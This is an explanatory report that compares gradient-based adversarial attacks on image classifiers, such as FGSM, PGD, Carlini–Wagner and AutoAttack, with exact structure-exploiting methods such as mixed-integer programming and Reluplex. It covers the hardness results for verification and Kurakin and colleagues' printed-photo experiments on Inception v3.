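# Are generic gradient-based adversarial attacks weaker than attacks that exploit a model's structure?

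## How the two kinds of attack search for an adversarial example

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The changed input is an adversarial example if the model was right before the change and the change stays within a stated limit. Most attacks are gradient attacks, which need only the slope of a loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) with respect to the input, and work the same way whatever the model's internal structure. Structure-exploiting attacks decide where to search by using the model's internal structure, such as the linear pieces of a neural network, the leaves of decision trees, or the stored training points of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Some of these attacks are exact, which means that if run to completion, they find the best adversarial example or prove that none exists.

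Researchers use attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. A weak attack makes a fragile model look robust, so it matters whether general gradient attacks, which take little compute, miss many adversarial examples that an attack exploiting the model's structure would find.

### One classifier and four distances

Inception v3 is a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It takes in a photograph as 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, 268,203 numbers in all. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested attacks on this network using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The simplest attack changed each colour value by at most 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, and roughly halved the share of images the network labelled correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016)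 fooled the same network in some cases by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

The 2 in Kurakin's experiment is the perturbation limit, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Many papers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 steps out of 255 appears as ε = 8/255. The size of a change also depends on the distance used to measure it, and four distances are in common use. The table uses each one to measure two changes to an Inception v3 input, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

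| Distance | What it measures | Every value moves by 1/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 268,203 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | about 1,052 | 1 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance (square root of the sum of squared changes) | about 2.03 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | about 0.004 | 1 |

The invisible change is 255 times smaller than the single altered value when measured by L∞, but about a thousand times larger when measured by L1. An attacker under an L∞ limit can therefore change every pixel slightly, while one under an L0 limit can change a few pixels by any amount. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance matches human perception perfectly. Most of the comparisons between attacks use L∞, and "within ε" refers to L∞ unless another distance is named.

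### How near, and is there one within ε?

About any one input an attacker can ask how near the closest adversarial example is, or only whether there is one within ε. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write both as optimisation problems. For an input x with correct label y, the "how near" question becomes

minimise d(x, x′) over all valid images x′ that the model does not label y,

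where d is the chosen distance. The smallest value is the minimum distortion of x. The "within ε" question becomes

maximise L(x′, y) over all valid images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. If the climb reaches an image that the model mislabels, the answer is yes.

An adversarial example exists within ε exactly when the minimum distortion is no larger than ε. A solver that can decide whether one exists can therefore also find the minimum distortion by binary search over ε, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Deciding whether one exists for each input in a test set, at a fixed ε, gives the adversarial error, which is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or that some change within ε would cause it to misclassify.

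Minimum distortion is the more informative quantity because it determines the answer to the yes-or-no question for every ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* that robustness rankings based on a single ε can depend heavily on the value chosen. When they changed the L2 limit from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defended models moved by at least five places.

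### Following the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes together. The attack adds ε to each value whose slope is positive, because raising that value makes the model's answer worse, and subtracts ε where the slope is negative. It changes all the values at once, each by the full amount allowed. This is the attack that halved Inception v3's accuracy.

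The method is exact for a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, because the slope is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25 its error rose from 1.6% to 99%, and no other change within the limit could have raised it further. In a deep network the slope changes along the way, so one long step can overshoot or continue in a direction that no longer helps the attack.

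Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

with a small step size α. After each step the projection Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the limit back to its edge, and the attack then measures the slope afresh at the new point. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the whole run from other starting points. Kurakin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure without the random start. They moved each colour value by 1 per step, which at ε = 8 meant ten steps.

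Both methods work inside a fixed ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack goes after the minimum distortion. Writing δ for the change to the image, it looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen distance. The function f compares the network's raw class scores: it is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants, and it stops at zero once the wanted class is in front. The first term holds the image close to the original and the second pushes it across into the wrong class, with the constant c setting the rate of exchange between them. If c is too small the image never crosses, and if it is too large the attack crosses by a needlessly long route. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and up to 10,000 gradient steps in each when they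 compared versions of the attack. They also swap the pixel values for a variable w, through the formula ½(tanh(w) + 1), so that any w at all yields a valid image and no clipping is necessary.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f before settling on this one. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used, which produced distortions three times as large as the best version did. The attack uses only gradients with all seven versions, so the strength of a gradient attack depends a good deal on which function the attacker differentiates.

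*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, a minimum-distortion attack called FAB, and a random search called Square Attack. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. It is now the standard set of attacks, and the public ranking *RobustBench* uses it to score defended image classifiers.

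### Access to the model

Computing a slope requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and all its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Square Attack needs only this access, since it tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's score for the correct class. A black-box attacker can also run a gradient attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that the result also fools the target.

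An attack can have white-box access without exploiting the model's structure. PGD needs the parameters to compute gradients, but the same code runs unchanged on any differentiable network, however it is built. Structure-exploiting attacks generally need white-box access too, but they also use it to take advantage of how the particular network is built.

### Four grades of using structure

How much more varies, and the literature falls roughly into four grades.

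| Grade | What guides the search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The slope of a standard loss | PGD |
| Adapted gradient | A slope reworked to suit one particular defence | Averaging the slope over repeated runs of a randomised model |
| Heuristic structural search | The model's pieces, explored with no guarantee | A solver that runs out of time and returns the nearest example so far |
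| Exact search | The model's pieces, explored until nothing is left to check | A complete verifier that runs to the end |

Adapted gradient attacks still follow the gradient, but the attacker also uses knowledge of how the defence works. Some defences add randomness to the model, so the slope at a given point varies each time it is computed. Against these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 computations of the slope before each PGD step. On the three models they attacked this way, the adversarial error was 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 percentage points higher than the defences' own papers had reported, although part of that gain may come from the other attacks in the battery. The organisers of RobustBench ask outsiders to submit adapted attacks, especially where AutoAttack may be overestimating a model's robustness.

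Exact search requires a model whose form a solver can handle. ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their input, qualify because the whole function is made of linear pieces. Tjeng and colleagues turn such a network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables record which units are switched on. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a different solver, Reluplex, and combined the two kinds of attack. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack to find an adversarial example, whose distance from the original image gave an upper limit on the minimum distortion. They then used Reluplex to check whether any adversarial example existed within a smaller distance, lowering the upper limit if Reluplex found one and raising the lower limit, initially zero, if it proved there was none.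 They repeated this until the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

On an ordinarily trained network with fewer than 100 hidden units, 38 of the 90 searches under L∞ finished. The other 52 ran out of time, so for each of those Carlini and colleagues kept the nearest adversarial example found. An unfinished search is a heuristic structural search. It has explored some of the network's pieces and may have found a closer example than the gradient attack did, but it can't rule out an even closer one in the pieces it hasn't explored.

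Whether generic gradient attacks are weaker therefore depends on the grade. Within the plain-gradient grade, both attacks use gradients, and the choice of loss can decide which is stronger. Against an adapted attack, the answer depends on whether the model has a defence that requires adaptation. A heuristic structural search may do better or worse than PGD, depending on the model and the time available. A completed exact search always does at least as well as a gradient attack because it returns the true optimum, but the size of the gap and the computation needed to close it remain open questions.

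### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.08 from an image, then 0.08 is an upper bound on that image's minimum distortion. Over a test set, the attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial error, because every input it breaks within ε counts toward that error. A better attack can only lower the upper bound and raise the lower one.

A failed search does not tighten either bound. If PGD finds no adversarial example within ε, there may be none, or PGD may have reached a local maximum of the loss and missed one. Mądry and colleagues think highly of PGD, but they concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated points where the loss is much higher.

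One attack can fail on a model where another succeeds. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every image they tried. Croce and Hein describe a defended CIFAR-10 model on which PGD with cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of the test images correctly classified, while PGD with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes, left none correctly classified. Such a model has gradient masking, which means that its gradients are absent or misleading even though adversarial examples exist.

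Attacks sometimes fail because of how they are run, which has little to do with the model. Liang and colleagues found that AutoAttack's default number of steps usually ends the search too early. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from a large pool of attacks. One of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, a difference they attribute to details such as the number of restarts. Even the higher score is relative to other gradient attacks, and the best result in the pool may still be some way above the true minimum distortion. Scionis and colleagues similarly object that AutoAttack provides no way to tell whether high measured robustness reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

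Only an exact method gives the true adversarial error. Tjeng and colleagues examined a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and was trained to resist changes up to ε = 0.4. PGD gave a lower bound of 39.22% on the adversarial error. An incomplete verifier, which can certify some inputs as safe but leaves others undecided, had given an upper bound of 62.49%. The exact figure was 48.98%, almost ten percentage points above PGD's, and they found it by producing an adversarial example or a proof of safety for every remaining image.

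That network has 4,804 ReLU units, and the verifier took about five seconds per image. On another MNIST network, with only 500 units and a much tighter limit of ε = 0.1, the same program often hit its time limit of 20 minutes per image. It could only show that the adversarial error was between 14.36% and 30.81%, while PGD gave a lower bound of 11.51%.

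## The theoretical case for each kind of attack

### Where the two coincide

On a weighted sum of the inputs, such as the logistic regression that told 3s from 7s, the fast gradient sign method leaves an exact attack nothing to improve on. Suppose the model scores an input x as w·x + b and is right as long as the score is positive. Moving one input value xᵢ by at most ε lowers the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker gets the full reduction from every value at once by moving each against the sign of its weight. That move is the fast gradient sign step. The score reaches zero when ε grows to

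|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

so this ratio is the minimum distortion in L∞.

With w = (3, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 4, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. The attack lowers the first value by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, reaching (0.5, 1.5), where the score is zero. Any further step in the same direction produces a wrong answer. Under L2, the best direction is given by the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 1.2), about 0.63 away.

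If every unit in a network outputs only its weighted sum, the layers combine into a single linear function, however many there are. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that linear programming can then determine whether a given output is reachable. The problem becomes harder when the units use ReLUs.

### One ReLU is enough to separate them

Let f be the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, so that an attack succeeds where f is negative. A network with one input, one ReLU and a direct connection from input to output can compute

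f(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · ReLU(x − 0.3)

The original input is x = 0, where f is 1, and the attacker may change x to any value between −1 and 1. At 0 the ReLU is off and f increases to the right, so a gradient attack that minimizes f moves left. It continues to the edge at −1, where f is still 0.5, and reports failure.

An exact attack solves one linear problem for each state of the ReLU.

| ReLU | Range of x | f in that range | Lowest value of f |
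|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −1 to 0.3 | 1 + 0.5x | 0.5, at x = −1 |
| On | 0.3 to 1 | 1.75 − 2x | −0.25, at x = 1 |

An adversarial example therefore exists at x = 1. The minimum distortion is 0.875, where the margin crosses zero. To reach that point from 0, the gradient attack would first have to climb to the peak at 0.3, which is opposite to the downhill direction it follows.

Random restarts help here. A run with small steps succeeds if it starts to the right of 0.3. A uniformly random start does so with probability 0.35, so ten independent starts all fail only about 1.3% of the time. Restarts help much less when many inputs must start on the right side at once. If the function is instead the average of a hundred copies of f, each with its own input, PGD moves each input to the left or right edge, depending on where it started. The average is negative only if more than two-thirds of the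 inputs end on the right, which happens from a random start with probability below one in a billion.

### Writing a ReLU for a solver

Checking the hundred-input version one state at a time would mean 2¹⁰⁰ linear problems. A mixed-integer linear program, with its yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, lets a solver avoid most of that work. Write z = x − 0.3 for the ReLU's input and y for its output. As x runs from −1 to 1, z runs from −1.3 to 0.7, and the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues use becomes

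y ≥ 0, y ≥ z

y ≤ 0.7a, y ≤ z + 1.3(1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

If a is 0, the third inequality forces y to 0. If a is 1, the fourth forces y to equal z. Those are the two states. Everything apart from the choice of a is linear.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a single linear program. This relaxed problem allows some combinations that the real network can't produce, so its answer is only a bound on the true one. The bound on the lowest value of f is exact here, and the linear program returns x = 1, a = 1 and f = −0.25. The bound is also exact for the average of a hundred copies, where the linear program finds the adversarial example in one pass and PGD would almost never reach it.

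Finding the minimum distortion takes a little more work. The relaxed problem shows that no adversarial example lies closer than 1/3. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.875, and the solver has to split the problem in two. With a = 0, the margin never falls below 0.5, so that half contains no adversarial examples. With a = 1, the minimum is 0.875, and the search ends. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several published verifiers are versions of this procedure. Each splits the problem, computes a lower and an upper bound for every part, and discards any part whose lower bound is worse than the best solution so far. Gradient descent can't rule out parts of the problem this way because it doesn't compute a lower bound.

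How much a solver can discard depends on the two constants, −1.3 and 0.7. Some earlier encodings used the larger magnitude for both sides, which replaces 0.7 with 1.3. The relaxed minimum of f then drops from −0.25 to −1, and the lower bound on the minimum distortion drops from 1/3 to zero, which gives no information. Tjeng and colleagues measured a related effect on an MNIST network. When they computed each unit's range over all valid images instead of only those within ε, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 58, and the mean number of sub-problems rose from about 2 to about 650.

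A small ε can remove the difficulty. If the attacker may move x by only 0.2, z stays between −0.5 and −0.1, so the ReLU is always off. The solver then doesn't need the variable a, the margin is a straight line over the whole permitted range, and the gradient attack is exact again. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs largely because most of the units never switched within the limit. Any gap between the two kinds of attack requires units that can switch, and those units also make exact search slow.

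### The case for gradients

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD constantly gets stuck on trained image classifiers, as one would expect given how many of their units can switch. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the limit would be, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find a significantly better maximum than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it.

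The conjecture concerns only gradient attacks, also called first-order attacks. It would be true of the hundred-input function above, on which every first-order attack that starts at random has much the same trouble. It counts against structure-exploiting attacks only if, on real networks, maxima better than those gradient attacks find are rare or only slightly better.

Restarts test the conjecture directly, and their effect is modest. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one start. Twenty restarts lowered this to 90.4%, and 100 steps with twenty restarts lowered it to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening PGD to 100 steps lowered a defended model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered it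 to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so sampling error may account for some of the difference, but restarts seem to have found examples that extra steps did not.

Failed random restarts are weak evidence against the existence of a rare, better maximum. If one start in a million leads to it, 100,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found two images on which PGD failed from all 100,000 random starts, with final losses tightly concentrated, as Mądry and colleagues had observed. Wang and colleagues' own attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the same starts.

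That attack first computes a pair of straight-line bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current point, and follows the slope of the bounds in place of the slope at the point itself. Then it hands over to PGD. The one-ReLU example shows why this can work: the slope at 0 sends the attack left, but straight-line bounds on f over the whole range from −1 to 1 fall to the right, with slope −0.375. (The actual attack has to keep its boxes fairly small, because the bounds get looser as the box grows.)

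Wang and colleagues regard this as a first-order attack and conclude that PGD is not the ultimate one. It's debatable whether the conjecture covers it, since the bounds are computed layer by layer and the resulting slope is not the gradient of the loss. In this report's terms, it is a heuristic structure-exploiting attack. They picked the two images because PGD failed on them and their attack didn't, so the images show that such cases exist but not how common they are. Over 1,024 test images and with equal running time, the attack broke 56.2% on one MNIST network, while PGD broke 39.2%. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had released, it broke 11.6% and PGD broke 7.2%, but Mądry and colleagues' longest PGD run had already broken about 11.6% on the similar network in their paper.

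A theorem also supports gradient attacks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and random weights, whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other. With d inputs, scaled so that the input vector has length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. So a step of roughly constant length along the gradient is enough, with high probability, to change the sign of the output. Relative to the input, that step shrinks as 1/√d. For an input the size of Inception v3's, √d is about 518.

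Over the distances that matter, such a network is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, so the formula for the linear case is nearly right. The theorem holds for ReLU networks if the hidden layer is wider than the input by a certain factor, but not exponentially wide. It does not cover trained weights. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, can produce networks that resist one-step attacks but not attacks that take several steps. They call explaining this an open challenge.

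### What the path of an attack reveals

Some researchers have recently studied the whole path that PGD takes, hoping to tell whether a failed attack was a good one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded 20 PGD steps on 3,000 images for each. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their average losses under attack followed similar curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but one network kept 8.35% accuracy at ε = 0.2 and the other kept 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

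The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1. The two networks had similar accuracies at that limit (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar loss curves are to be expected. The result on gradient directions is more useful. Between the first steps of the attack, the gradient's direction changed little on the network trained at 0.1 (average cosine similarity 0.76) and a lot on the one trained at 0.2 (0.20), though the second network was at least as robust at both limits. A steady gradient direction also doesn't prove that the attack searched thoroughly. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient points the same way at every step and the loss rises smoothly to a plateau, but the attack finishes at the wrong end of the interval.

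PGD can miss adversarial examples when its path keeps changing direction. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it guessed the right label. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its gradients were small and kept changing direction, so each step gained little and the next often undid it. But adversarial examples made on the ordinary network still fooled it, so PGD had missed examples that existed. Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture on networks where different PGD runs gave similar results, so it gives no assurance about networks like this one.

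### The price of certainty

The argument for exact search is simpler. If the search finishes, it can't do worse than PGD. The only objection is that it may not finish. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLUs splits into 2ⁿ linear problems in the worst case. That is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ problems for the 500-unit MNIST network on which Tjeng and colleagues' verifier often ran out of time.

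When a network has few inputs, not all of these combinations can occur. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches on or off across a flat boundary in the input space. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses the classical result that m such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into a number of regions that grows at most as mᵈ. Ten units with two inputs produce at most 56 regions, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as inputs, the limit on regions no longer rules out any of the 1,024.

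Katz and colleagues argued that no cleverer method will avoid this in general, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here checking only requires running the network on the proposed input. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

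The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

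which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the y values of all n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

The proof must keep the inputs at 0 or 1, because setting every variable to ½ would otherwise satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues add units that compute ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a small δ and require the result to lie between 0 and δ. This condition still allows x = ½, which gives 0. Requiring the result to equal δ fixes the problem, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer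 and one output.

Later work examines how simple a network must be for the problem to become easy. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that one input and four units per layer are enough for NP-completeness if the network can be deep. The proof stores a true-or-false assignment in the digits of a single number, written in base 4 with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64, and successive layers read off the digits and check the clauses. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and it remains open for two or three when the input can be any number between 0 and 1. The four-unit network has only one input to search, but the solutions may occupy a few tiny intervals among 2ⁿ candidates, where n is now the number of variables, so neither gradients nor a fine grid would be likely to find one.

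*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) analyses algorithms that decide whether a network with ℓ layers and d inputs ever gives a positive output. These algorithms take roughly N^((ℓ−1)d) time, where N is the number of bits needed to write the network down. The paper also proves that no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)², assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

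These results also limit gradient attacks. PGD with a fixed number of steps runs in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP there must be ReLU networks on which an adversarial example exists and PGD misses it. A fixed number of random restarts doesn't change this, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems quickly, which few expect. The exact attack also fails on the hardest networks, because it runs out of time.

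### Why defending is harder than attacking

Katz and colleagues' theorem covers any linear condition on a network's inputs and outputs, and adversarial examples are a special case that might have been easier. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it isn't. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ε of a given input is NP-complete under L∞, and under L1 and L2 as well. They then asked how hard the defender's problem is by comparison. Written out, the two questions are

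Attack: is there an x′ within ε of x that the model labels differently from x?

The defence problem is to decide whether there are parameters θ with which the model gives every x′ within ε of x the same label as x.

An attacker can check a candidate input by running the model once, but a defender checking a candidate set of parameters must show that no adversarial example exists, which is as hard as the attacker's whole problem. Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which consists of the problems that would be in NP if one could get instant answers to NP problems. Computer scientists generally believe that this class is larger than NP. If so, a defender with a perfect, instant attack program would still face a hard problem, even when protecting a single input.

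In the theorem, the defender can choose only from a specified set of valid parameters. Some restriction is necessary, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Like the other hardness results, the theorem is about the worst case, and the networks in the proof are built to encode logical formulas. Marro and Lombardi nonetheless offer it as an explanation of why researchers keep breaking published defences. That seems plausible up to a point, but gradient attacks broke most of those defences, and they don't solve the attacker's problem exactly either.

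A defence that runs while the model is in use can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's example, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if the attack finds a different label within ε. If an attacker changes x by at most ε to produce x′, and the model labels x′ differently, then x is itself an adversarial example for x′, so the exact attack succeeds and Counter-Attack flags x′. To evade the check, the attacker must make a larger change and find a point with no differently labelled input within ε, which is a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the check will also flag unaltered inputs that lie near a decision boundary.

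The asymmetry between attackers and defenders gives no reason to expect gradient attacks to beat exact attacks on a particular network, or the reverse, because both are methods of attack.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hardness of exact verification doesn't depend on weights lining up perfectly, and that a little noise doesn't remove it in general. He encodes 3-SAT in a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. He uses formulas that either can be satisfied completely or always leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. As the number of clauses grows, the gap in the network's output between these two cases grows faster than the combined effect of the noise, so the noise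 almost never changes the answer. No exact verifier is therefore fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems quickly. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Some of these problems can be solved in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. They proved several safety properties and found that the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty also depends on ε, even for the same network, so size isn't a reliable guide to it.

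No theorem here establishes how far a gradient attack falls short on a trained network, and small changes to the one-ReLU function can make the shortfall almost any size. If the ReLU switches on at −0.1 instead of 0.3, the gradient at 0 points the right way and the attack succeeds at once. If it switches on at 0.9 and the drop after it is steep enough to bring f below zero by x = 1, a random start succeeds only 5% of the time and ten restarts all fail about 60% of the time. Finding out which case a trained network resembles takes measurement, and the most direct measurements come from networks small enough for an exact attack to finish.

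## Printed photographs, eyeglasses and 3D objects: the early physical-world attacks

In the comparisons so far, the attacker sets every input value exactly. Someone attacking a face scanner or a self-driving car can only change the scene that the camera records. Printing and photographing an image usually alters it more than an attack does, so it was unclear at first whether adversarial examples would still work afterward. In the experiments, the attack that did best on digital files did worst on photographs.

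### Inception v3 through a phone camera

Kurakin and colleagues tested three gradient attacks on printed images. Two were the one-step fast gradient sign method and their own repeated version of it, the basic iterative attack. The third aims for a particular wrong answer. It finds the class that the network considers least likely for the image, and then takes small steps that make that class more likely:

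xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y_LL)))

Here y_LL is the least likely class, and Clip keeps every colour value within ε of the original. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of sled dog, so an attack that only moves the prediction away from the correct class often just changes one breed to a similar one. The least-likely-class attack produces larger mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

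Kurakin and colleagues picked 102 images at random for each combination of attack and ε (2, 4, 8 or 16). They printed the original and attacked versions on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out the images, which Inception v3 then classified.

To isolate the effect of the camera, they defined a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the camera makes harmless:

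d = Σ C(xₖ) · (1 − C(x′ₖ)) · C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σ C(xₖ) · (1 − C(x′ₖ))

C is 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, x′ₖ is the attacked version of image xₖ, and T stands for printing, photographing and cropping. The denominator counts the images that the network labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The numerator counts how many of those the network labels correctly again after T.

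At ε = 16 the results were as follows.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of the originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The ranking on photos is the reverse of the ranking on files. The least-likely-class attack broke nearly every file, but in photographs it cost the network only 11 percentage points of accuracy compared with photographs of the unaltered originals. The one-step attack cost it 43 points. (Accuracy under the one-step attack hardly moved, although the camera rescued an eighth of the broken images, because about as many others went from right to wrong.)

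Each row of the table comes from a different random set of about 100 images, so small differences mean little. The gap between 36.4% and 60.0% is much too large to be chance. The gap between the one-step and basic iterative attacks is less certain, and it reversed slightly at ε = 4, where accuracy on photos was 52.9% under the one-step attack and 48.0% under the iterative one. However, the iterative attack had the higher destruction rate at all four limits.

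### Why the stronger attacks were more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, with the exact values of many pixels adapted to one another. A camera disturbs those values and the effect is lost. The two-input linear model from the theoretical section, with weights 3 and −1 and a score of 2 at (1, 1), shows how this can happen. At ε = 0.6, a gradient attack lowers the first input and raises the second, reaching (0.4, 1.6), where the score is −0.4 and the answer is wrong. If the camera then blurs the image by replacing both values with their average, both become 1 again and the score returns to 2.

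The size of the change may also matter. The one-step attack changes almost every colour value by the full 16, while the iterative attacks change some by less, so the one-step attack's printed perturbation is larger. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from co-adaptation. The least-likely-class attack also has a different goal from the other two, so we can't attribute its fragility to the number of steps alone.

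An attacker who can choose which image to print would pick one that already works well as a file, so in a second experiment Kurakin and colleagues selected 102 images for each condition that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, with a confidence of at least 0.8. At ε = 16, this selection lowered the destruction rate for the one-step attack from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised it from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative attack and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The increases surprised Kurakin and colleagues, since one would expect the selected images to survive the camera better. They suggest that the iterative attacks reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that a photograph destroys. The filter may also have favoured images that are easy to recognise, which the network would recover more readily, but that can't be the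 whole explanation because the same filter made the one-step attack more durable.

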